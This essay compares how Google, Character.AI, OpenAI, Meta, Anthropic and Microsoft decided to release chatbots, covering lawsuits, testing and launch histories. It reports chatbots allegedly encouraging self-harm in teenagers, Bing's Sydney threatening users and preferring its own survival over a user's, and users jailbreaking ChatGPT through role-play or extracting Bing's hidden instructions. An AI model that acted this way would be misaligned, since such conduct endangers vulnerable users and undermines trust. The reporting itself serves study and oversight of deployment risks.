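Dean made that comparison at the time, to colleagues who could have contradicted him, while Pichai gave his account more than three years later. Google also changed course within months of ChatGPT's launch, which weakens the quality explanation because LaMDA's faults are unlikely to have gone away so quickly. Most likely the faults were real, and Google had an unusually strong reason to worry about them because people might trust its search engine less, which is what the decision rule means by exposure. Internal emails about the refusals would be better evidence than any of these statements, since they might show how much weight executives gave to each reason.

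### What Character.AI launched

Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened it to the public ten months later, before ChatGPT existed. Users talk to invented characters or create their own. *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears* (Duffy, 2025) describes romantic partners, language tutors and a "Therapist" that claimed to be licensed, with a disclaimer that it was not a real person or a licensed professional. The characters also described their own gestures and facial expressions.

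The service had some safeguards from early on. Each chat carried a reminder that everything the characters said was made up, and a filter blocked sexual material, though users kept looking for ways around it. The terms required users to be at least 13, or 16 in Europe, but the company relied on them to give their real age. The company does not seem to have published any tests comparable to Google's.

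The reminder that everything was fiction addressed much of what had worried Google, because a fictional character's factual errors would not embarrass anyone. But it did little for users who knew that a character was invented and became attached to it anyway.

In March 2023, Character.AI raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. It had no revenue at the time, Harrison Dupré notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). By 2025 it was reporting about 20 million users a month.

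In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology, rehire both founders and hire dozens of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models and has since moved to OpenAI. Google did not buy the company, so the app, its users and its legal liabilities stayed with Character.AI. The hypothesis would predict a deal like this, because Google got the people and the technology without putting its name on a companion app. But Google may simply have wanted Shazeer back, and it could hire him faster than it could get a full takeover past competition regulators.

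### The lawsuits over harm to minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders, Google and Alphabet over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February at age 14. According to her complaint, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbots had damaged his mental health, and that Character.AI neither told her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

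Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases, accusing the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm. In one case, a chatbot allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

The case against Google depended on the chatbot's history. MEXC News' *Gugatan Character AI* reports that the families argued Character.AI's founders had created the underlying system while working on LaMDA, and had left after Google declined to release it. Google answered that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its model. Both accounts could be true, since engineers can use what they learned at a former employer without that employer having any say in what they build.

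Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's case. HNGN's *Google and Character.AI to Resolve Multiple Lawsuits Over Teen Safety* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the company's motion to dismiss on those grounds. The judge also let claims against Google go ahead. But at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The screenshots of conversations in Garcia's complaint are fairly direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

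No court will decide these cases if the settlements hold. On 7 January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and court documents show that they also settled four other families' cases, according to ABC 17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. In October, RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) described all five cases as settled. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost Google bore. A defendant may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid a jury trial and weeks of press coverage about a child's death.

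### The limits on minors, and the bankruptcy

Character.AI added most of its protections for children after the first lawsuits. Duffy lists a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis line, a more restrictive model for users under 18, and an optional weekly email that tells parents about their child's activity.

The company went much further in late 2025, three years after launch, when it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then it capped teenagers' use at two hours a day and lowered the cap in steps. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* quotes the company as calling this "the right thing to do". The company was also under pressure, as the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected minors, and senators had just proposed a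 ban on AI companions for children.

State governments then brought cases too. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots had "preyed on children". In May Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) describes newly unredacted parts of Kentucky's complaint, including conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, but the company had added more safeguards by then, so that result is weak evidence of what the chatbots did in 2025.

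Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that the company blamed lawsuits and regulators, the cost of staff and computing power, and a business model that had never made a profit. Character.AI also complained that Google had hired its founders instead of investing in it. Because the company cited so many causes, the bankruptcy is weak evidence of how much the alleged harms to children cost it.

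In early December Character.ai announced that it would sell its app and business to a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* notes that a judge still had to approve the sales. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. More than 40 state attorneys general had objected to the sale process, partly because Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. An earlier ruling let the process continue but did not approve the protection Disney and those employees had sought from legal claims.

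Private lawsuits against Character.AI and government investigations of the company were still open in December. Bankruptcy normally pauses private claims and leaves claimants competing with other creditors, while states can usually keep enforcing their laws. This is close to the problem Shavell described, in which a company cannot pay for all the harm it may have done. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than 2 per cent of what Google paid in 2024.

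Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Google's own chatbot, Gemini, helped a 13-year-old girl plan to kill herself. The case does not concern Character.AI, and its claims are also untested.

### How good an experiment is it?

Several other things changed along with the chatbot's owner, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of ownership on the decision to release. In an ideal experiment, a parent company and an independent lab would each have the same chatbot to release or withhold.

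| | LaMDA at Google | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could approve a launch | Google's executives | The founders and their board |
| Intended use | General conversation | Role play, entertainment and companionship |
| Early users | Staff, paid testers and small invited groups | Anyone who gave an old enough age |
| Training | Google's data, with safety and groundedness training | The start-up's own models, with few published details |
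| Other business at stake | Search advertising | None |

Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release a chatbot while they were still at Google, but they couldn't do so until they had left. So even if bolder people tend to found start-ups, the founders' boldness doesn't explain why Google withheld its chatbot and their start-up released one.

The founders' move from Google to their own start-up changed who had the final say. The case is a good test of whether ownership matters, but it gives little evidence of why. Google's executives may have refused because of its search business, because they feared lawsuits, or because they cared more about possible harm than the founders did, and the founders' departure would look the same in each case. The start-up's decision is also easier to explain because the product changed. Factual mistakes do less damage in a role-playing app, so even a cautious company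 might have released one sooner than a general assistant.

The case is even weaker evidence that Google's caution would have protected children. The families described attachments that grew over months, while LaMDA's safety test scored replies one at a time. Its testers were paid workers, and 25- to 34-year-olds were overrepresented among them. Google could have raised LaMDA's score to the human level and still missed this kind of harm. Its researchers had acknowledged that they could not measure dependence, but none of the explanations for the delay mentions it.

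Character.AI had no other business to protect, but it still had a lot to lose. By the end of 2026, its remaining business was worth a small fraction of its old valuation, but the founders had left more than two years earlier. Garcia named them personally in her lawsuit and they were parties to the settlement, but they had made their deal with Google two months before she sued.

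## How OpenAI launched ChatGPT

OpenAI was mostly slow to release its models until late 2022, although the hypothesis would lead us to expect quick releases because the company had no older business to protect. It took nine months to publish one language model, and it made people apply to use the next. Then it prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks and opened it to everyone at once.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

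GPT-2 was a base model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built it in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and published only the smallest when it announced the model in February 2019. It released the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so the team could watch what people did with one size before deciding whether to release the next.

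Four institutions studied GPT-2 between the stages of its release. Cornell tested whether GPT-2's disinformation fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from versions that had been trained further. OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but none of them seemed to have the skill or resources to do much.

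The lack of visible misuse was reassuring about amateurs but much less so about governments, which do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with language models. There may also have been little visible misuse because the delay had helped people prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Cornell's results fit the second explanation fairly well, at least for the last stage. According to OpenAI's announcement of the largest model, readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest model.

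OpenAI could not have held GPT-2 back for much longer. A group at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers.

Solaiman and colleagues also warned about something very like ChatGPT. They thought amateurs would struggle to consistently get convincing text from GPT-2, and that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk would be "a substantial threat". They cited Microsoft's Tay as a reason to design future products with hostile users in mind. Three years later OpenAI built an easy interface itself, but kept the ability to monitor it and shut it off.

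GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish them. From June 2020 it let selected developers send requests to the model through an API, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. Developers needed its approval before offering the public a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI said this arrangement let it respond to misuse, and also that selling access would pay for its research. It therefore had a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so its decision to do so is weaker evidence of caution than its handling of GPT-2.

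The rules were particularly strict about open-ended chatbots. In September 2021, The Register reported that OpenAI had cut off Project December, a service that let people create a chatbot with any personality they liked, after its developer, Jason Rohrer, refused to add a content filter and automated monitoring. One man had used the service to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI was still cautious in the spring of 2022, when it admitted people to its image generator, DALL·E 2, in batches from a waiting list. It dropped the list in late September, two months before it launched ChatGPT.

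### The decision in November 2022

OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved its chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there had found the chatbot especially useful. OpenAI changed its mind in November, after the specialised tools failed to catch on internally and as Stable Diffusion and similar products were drawing attention to AI.

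Outside testers had been more enthusiastic. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge (2024) that two friends of the team, both company founders, had talked to the chatbot for 12 to 16 hours a day. With two weeks left in November, John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder leading the work, decided to launch on the 30th. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim said that much of the system already existed but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so the team spent much of the time before launch red-teaming it.

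Competition probably affected the timing of the launch. In The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried after hearing rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Sam Altman was already thinking about rivals on 1 October 2022, when he emailed the board to propose releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email came out in a later lawsuit, and Willison reproduces it.

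The email concerns a different model, so it is not direct evidence of why OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But it shows that an independent lab can expect to lose a lot by waiting, even if it has no core business for a rival to threaten. In the decision rule, *W* can come from an opportunity a company hopes to win as well as from profits it already has.

OpenAI called the launch a "research preview". In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that staff saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and a way to find its flaws through public feedback. The label also helped OpenAI by lowering expectations and making mistakes easier to excuse, but staff seem to have meant it. According to the Atlantic account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and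 the highest guess was 100,000.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days and, by some estimates, 100 million in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). The staff's highest guess had been 100,000, though only for the first week. A fault that harmed one user in 100,000 would have harmed about one person in a trial of that size, but about 1,000 among 100 million users. Two weeks of red-teaming is easier to defend for the smaller trial. OpenAI could have kept the trial small by capping the number of accounts, as it had with DALL·E 2.

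### Who did not know

According to the same Atlantic account, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. The team building ChatGPT did its own red-teaming, but some of the people whose job was to raise concerns had no chance to raise them about this product.

Some of OpenAI's directors say they did not know about the launch beforehand either. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of it on Twitter. She repeated the claim under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). By "the board" she must mean its outside members, because Altman and Brockman were also directors.

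Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had gone ahead without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so neither witness was neutral. The court dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the dismissal does not show whether the two women described the launch accurately.

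The best reason to believe them is how Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, answered Toner in 2024. In the passage quoted by Business Insider, they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. This explains why management might not have thought the launch worth the board's time, but it does not contradict Toner's account of how the directors found out.

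OpenAI's board had the formal power to stop a release that management considered safe, but that power was of little use for ChatGPT because the board had not heard about the launch. In practice, the decision seems to have rested with the team and OpenAI's executives, who considered the launch minor.

### What OpenAI had tested before

Taylor and Summers were right that ChatGPT was not built from scratch. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), it came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then trained it with nearly the same methods as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions better. OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default model in its API in January 2022.

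OpenAI had tested InstructGPT fairly thoroughly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, compared it with GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic replies when told to be respectful, but was no better on the tests of bias. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions.

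These results gave OpenAI good reason to think human feedback would reduce some faults. But they could not show how well ChatGPT would refuse harmful requests, because InstructGPT mostly did what people asked.

| | Before ChatGPT | New in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A GPT-3.5 model in public use since March 2022 | A version trained further for conversation |
| Human feedback | Rankings of replies, mostly to single instructions | Rankings of replies within conversations |
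| Harmful requests | InstructGPT usually complied | Training to refuse many of them |
| Filter | A moderation tool that developers could add | The same tool, built into the product |
| Users | People with a developer account, who paid after a free allowance | Anyone with a free account |

Even the eight months of public use covered less than they seem to, because until the week ChatGPT launched, the public had used a close relative of it that was trained differently. VentureBeat, quoting the company Scale, reported on launch day that the older GPT-3.5 model, davinci-002, had learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated replies. Its successor, davinci-003, was the first to use full reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI had released it only that week.

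In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, changed its answer when a question was reworded, or followed harmful instructions. The post included no test scores, no description of the red-teaming and no figures for how often these faults occurred. OpenAI had published a system card for DALL·E 2 that April but did not publish one for ChatGPT.

OpenAI also explained why it was hard to train the model to stop inventing facts. During reinforcement learning, there was no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Human demonstrations could also mislead it, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers wrote examples based on what they knew themselves. If a trainer wrote a correct answer that the model had no way of knowing, the model could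 learn to answer confidently when it didn't know the answer.

Testing of the new parts of the system was therefore brief, and some of the people who might have objected could not do so. It is harder to judge how narrow the testing was, because OpenAI did not publish what the red team looked for. ChatGPT had so much earlier work behind it that calling it untested would be unfair, but most of that work did not cover strangers holding long conversations with a chatbot that was supposed to refuse some requests.

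### Why Galactica closed and ChatGPT stayed open

Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022, at about the time OpenAI's team began its sprint. Meta had trained the model on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. It published the weights and put a free demo online, but took the demo down on its third day.

Scientists had quickly found that Galactica invented facts and references, sometimes attributing nonexistent papers to real researchers. Others got it to write encyclopedia articles on the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and complained that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta had warned on the site that language models could make things up.

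ChatGPT made things up too, and OpenAI published much the same warning.

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer promised | Summaries of research, encyclopedia articles, solved equations | An early demo of a conversational assistant |
| Intended users | Scientists and students | Anyone |
| Refusals | A filter on certain topics | Training to refuse, plus a filter |
| Owner | Meta, a social media company | OpenAI, an independent lab |
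| What happened | Demo closed on day three, weights still available | Stayed open and grew |

The difference in what the companies claimed probably mattered most. Meta's paper presented Galactica as a possible new interface for science, so when it invented a reference, it failed at its main job. People asked ChatGPT for poems, jokes, code and explanations, many of which they could enjoy or check for themselves. Galactica's first users were also unusually good at spotting its mistakes, because they asked about their own research. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, said about a year later that people's expectations had been too far ahead of the research.

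Refusals helped ChatGPT as well. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that it declined questions about people and current events, saying it had no internet access. This kept it away from some subjects where it would have embarrassed OpenAI. Galactica's filter blocked searches on subjects such as racism and AIDS, which annoyed researchers who had good reasons to ask, but allowed a query about crushed glass. Users got around ChatGPT's refusals within days, often by asking it to play a character, but this took deliberate effort, and the resulting screenshots looked more like tricks than ordinary use.

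Ownership is a less convincing explanation. Meta already had a reputation for spreading misinformation on Facebook, so Galactica's false science could have hurt it more than it would have hurt OpenAI. But Meta's profits came from advertising on social networks, and people don't need to trust Meta's scientific answers to use those. Three months earlier, Meta had opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public and kept it online after it repeated conspiracy theories about the 2020 election. If Meta had closed Galactica to protect its core business, it should have closed BlenderBot too.

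Meta also had less to gain by persisting. Galactica was a research demo without a business plan, and its intended users were the people complaining. OpenAI wanted feedback from the public and was getting more of it every day. The comparison is therefore better evidence about *G* than about exposure. Meta, a parent company, also released a risky model to the public two weeks before OpenAI did, which counts against any version of the hypothesis based on size alone.

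### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic has said it could have released a chatbot earlier. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It said it worried that showing off a more capable model would speed up the whole industry. Unlike Google's fear of embarrassment, this concern applies even to a chatbot that never makes a mistake.

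*Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that is believable because the sender gives something up to make it. Any lab can say that it cares about safety, but a careless lab would have little reason to give up sales. The paper classes the lost revenue as an "installment cost", which Anthropic could not recover later, and contrasts Anthropic's restraint with the rush that followed ChatGPT.

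Helen Toner, one of the paper's three writers, was still on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman complained to her about the paper's criticism of the company a month before the board dismissed him. Toner is a source for both the paper's comparison of the two labs and the claim about the board, though her position does not make the paper's argument wrong.

More basically, hardly anyone received the signal in time. Few outsiders knew in 2022 that Anthropic was holding anything back, and the company explained why when it was about to start selling Claude. If the Atlantic's reporting is right, OpenAI's leaders heard only that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and they sped up. Holding a model back can make a race worse if a rival thinks the developer is preparing to release it.

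Anthropic's decision to delay Claude looks enormously expensive in hindsight because ChatGPT was so successful, but OpenAI's own staff did not foresee that success. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022 and may have thought it was giving up only a modest amount of attention and revenue it did not yet need. Early Claude may also have needed more work. None of this means Anthropic was insincere, but the delay is weaker evidence of its sincerity than the eventual cost suggests.

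Claude is still a counterexample to the hypothesis. Anthropic had no core business to protect and says it had a usable chatbot, but it waited. Character.AI and OpenAI were in a similar position and did not wait. The most obvious difference is the founders' beliefs. The decision rule roughly allows for this, because under it founders can count harm that they would never bear themselves.

### The argument over testing on the public

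OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In the launch post, it described ChatGPT as the latest step in releasing increasingly safe and useful systems, with each release informing the next. It asked users to report harmful replies, especially ones that could come up in ordinary use, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback. It later added that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adapt before more powerful systems arrive. On this view, the alternative is to build in secret and surprise everyone with a much more capable system.

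*Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, had already reported that the abuse found on GPT-3 was often not the kind the company had feared most. OpenAI had worried about political disinformation, but the real cases included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. A red team could easily have missed both, because it starts from someone's idea of what might go wrong.

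The objection is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to take part in a test. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2016 that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society and proposed conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly. Those affected should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw, a legitimate public body should approve it, and the developer should scale it up deliberately so that early mistakes stay small.

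ChatGPT's launch met some of these conditions. OpenAI told users that the system was unfinished and published a list of its faults. Users could stop at any time, and OpenAI could shut the service down. But no public body approved the launch, and the number of users grew far faster than OpenAI had planned. OpenAI's warnings also did nothing for people who never used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's errors caused problems almost immediately, including for people who weren't using it. Within a week of the launch, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. Too many of them looked right but were wrong, and the volunteers who checked answers could not keep up. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the opposing lawyers spent time looking for them. The judge fined the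 two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the two said he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, so OpenAI's warnings had not effectively reached him.

Public use also exposed problems that OpenAI then fixed. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over OpenAI's handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check for new users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. This supports the case for releasing a system to learn from its use, but OpenAI made these changes only after a regulator forced it to, and it could have foreseen both complaints without 100 million users.

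The record on adaptation is similarly mixed. New York City's public schools banned ChatGPT from their networks in January 2023 and reversed the ban in May, when the head of the school system said that the first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. That was quick for a large bureaucracy, but the schools had no time to prepare before the experiment began. OpenAI's rivals adapted too, by rushing out their own chatbots.

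Public feedback on ChatGPT has helped OpenAI with some faults more than others. OpenAI said it used lessons from ChatGPT in preparing GPT-4, which it tested for about six months before release. But the public's reports did not stop its models from confidently inventing facts, a fault OpenAI already knew about and had listed as ChatGPT's first limitation on launch day. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that common tests still rewarded models for guessing when they should have admitted uncertainty.

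The strength of OpenAI's case depends on how many people it takes to find a fault. If a dangerous kind of reply appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 5,000 conversations have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. If 10,000 invited users hold ten conversations each, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. A million conversations would produce about ten such replies, though somebody would still have to recognise and report them.

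So red-teaming alone would probably have missed such a fault, and OpenAI was right that it needed real users, but it did not need all of them in the first week. A waiting list like DALL·E 2's would have provided much of the same information while exposing far fewer people. It would also have slowed the launch in a month when OpenAI's leaders reportedly thought a competitor was about to launch first.

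## Microsoft's chatbots, from Tay to Bing

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay to the American public more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tay lasted less than a day on Twitter. In February 2023 Microsoft tried again with a far more capable chatbot in its search engine, Bing. This time it admitted people from a waiting list, a precaution OpenAI had not taken with ChatGPT. Even so, within ten days users were sharing conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or said it loved them.

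### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. They designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which it said had 40 million users, and wanted to know whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

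Two days later, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, described the preparations in an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). His team had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay, particularly to make it pleasant to talk to. The team had also prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the kind that occurred within 24 hours, when a group of users worked together to make Tay post racist and sexist messages. According to Semafor, it used a racial slur and called feminism a "cancer". Microsoft then took it offline.

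Lee did not say what weakness the users had exploited. Press reports at the time described people telling Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, but that explains only some of the messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own.

Tay predated the kind of large language model behind ChatGPT, which uses the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and added material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay kept learning after its launch. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains that Tay used people's responses to refine how it talked to others, so a hostile group could change what everyone else saw. By contrast, a conversation with ChatGPT or Bing's chatbot does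 not alter the model's weights, and its direct effect ends when the user starts a new conversation.

Lee drew two lessons that are hard to follow together. Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users, but he also thought nobody could predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, which meant testing with many people, often in public. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

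The hypothesis fits Tay. Fortune described it as a research project that might never become a product, so Microsoft had little revenue to gain and little to lose beyond some embarrassment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later said that Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems before trying again. Managers could also have learned the less reassuring lesson that a chatbot can fail in public without hurting sales of Windows or Office, though it is a guess whether any of them thought this.

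### Sydney's first users

Microsoft began testing a chat feature for Bing in India in late 2020, under the code name Sydney. It told reporters that this version ran on "earlier models" than the one it launched in 2023.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes the exchange she posted. Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen to or believe her, and that she was "alone and powerless". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they closely resemble what American users saw three months later. Bloomberg found another complaint, in which Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" when asked about giving feedback. The support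 worker who replied to the complaints asked whether they were about Bing.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later conceded his team had missed some cases. But Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies that dated back at least to November. Both accounts could be true if the engineers tuning the models were working from their own tests, or if nobody had told Parakhin.

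In either case, the limited trial in India served its purpose, because some of the small number of people who used the chatbot found the fault that would later embarrass Microsoft. They complained on a public forum, but the people planning the launch apparently didn't see the complaints.

### The February preview

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that testers in 169 countries had given 71 per cent of the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. The post also said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or a user could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought most people would never see this because it took so much prompting.

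The next day The New York Times published its columnist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. It also insisted that he was not happily married. Roose had invited some of this by asking about its hidden "shadow self", but he had not asked for a declaration of love, and the chatbot kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject.

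Others received threats. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published some of the chatbot's hidden instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts and called him a threat to its security. It added that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The chatbot had no means of harming him, but the exchange showed that the public could influence Bing by writing about it online, because Bing could search the web and ChatGPT then could not.

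Microsoft revealed in March that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. OpenAI, which built the model, released it under its own name on 14 March, up to five weeks after people on Bing's waiting list began using it.

### Why shorter conversations helped

On 17 February Microsoft limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It said the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If the 50 messages include Bing's replies, those conversations lasted at least 25 turns, well beyond the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. Microsoft was therefore probably right that most people would never see the problem, but on a service with 100,000 conversations a day, at least 1,000 would have lasted long enough to risk it.

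Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the system sent the model each new prompt together with the recent conversation, any search results and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions written by Microsoft. The instructions make up a large part of this text after one question, but their share shrinks as the conversation grows, and after thirty turns most of the text may be conversation. Because a language model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, thirty turns of quarrelling make another quarrelsome reply more likely. The text also includes the model's own replies, so a strange answer makes further strange answers more likely.

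Microsoft gave a similar explanation, saying that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A new session removes the old conversation and leaves only the instructions and the new question.

A cap on conversation length limits how long a failure can last. Suppose that on every turn there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a conversation goes wrong, and that it then stays wrong until the user starts again. About 2.5 per cent of five-turn conversations would go wrong, compared with 22 per cent of 50-turn ones. A user who split 50 turns into ten five-turn sessions would set off about as many failures as in one long conversation, but none could last more than five turns. In practice, the chance per turn seems to rise as a conversation gets longer, in which case the cap also prevents some failures from starting.

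The cap did not fix the model, and it prevented long conversations that people had been enjoying. Microsoft quickly relaxed it, and by 8 March allowed ten turns a session and 120 a day, Digital Trends reported. Shortly before that, Microsoft had begun tagging the text so that the model could distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. The tags addressed the model's confusion more directly than a cap could.

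### What Microsoft tested, and who objected

Microsoft published a fairly detailed account of its preparations in *The new Bing*. Microsoft and OpenAI staff began red-teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, with no safeguards in place, to see what harm the model could do. A separate group with varied expertise then attacked the Bing chatbot over several rounds, while other testers used it normally and looked for faults.

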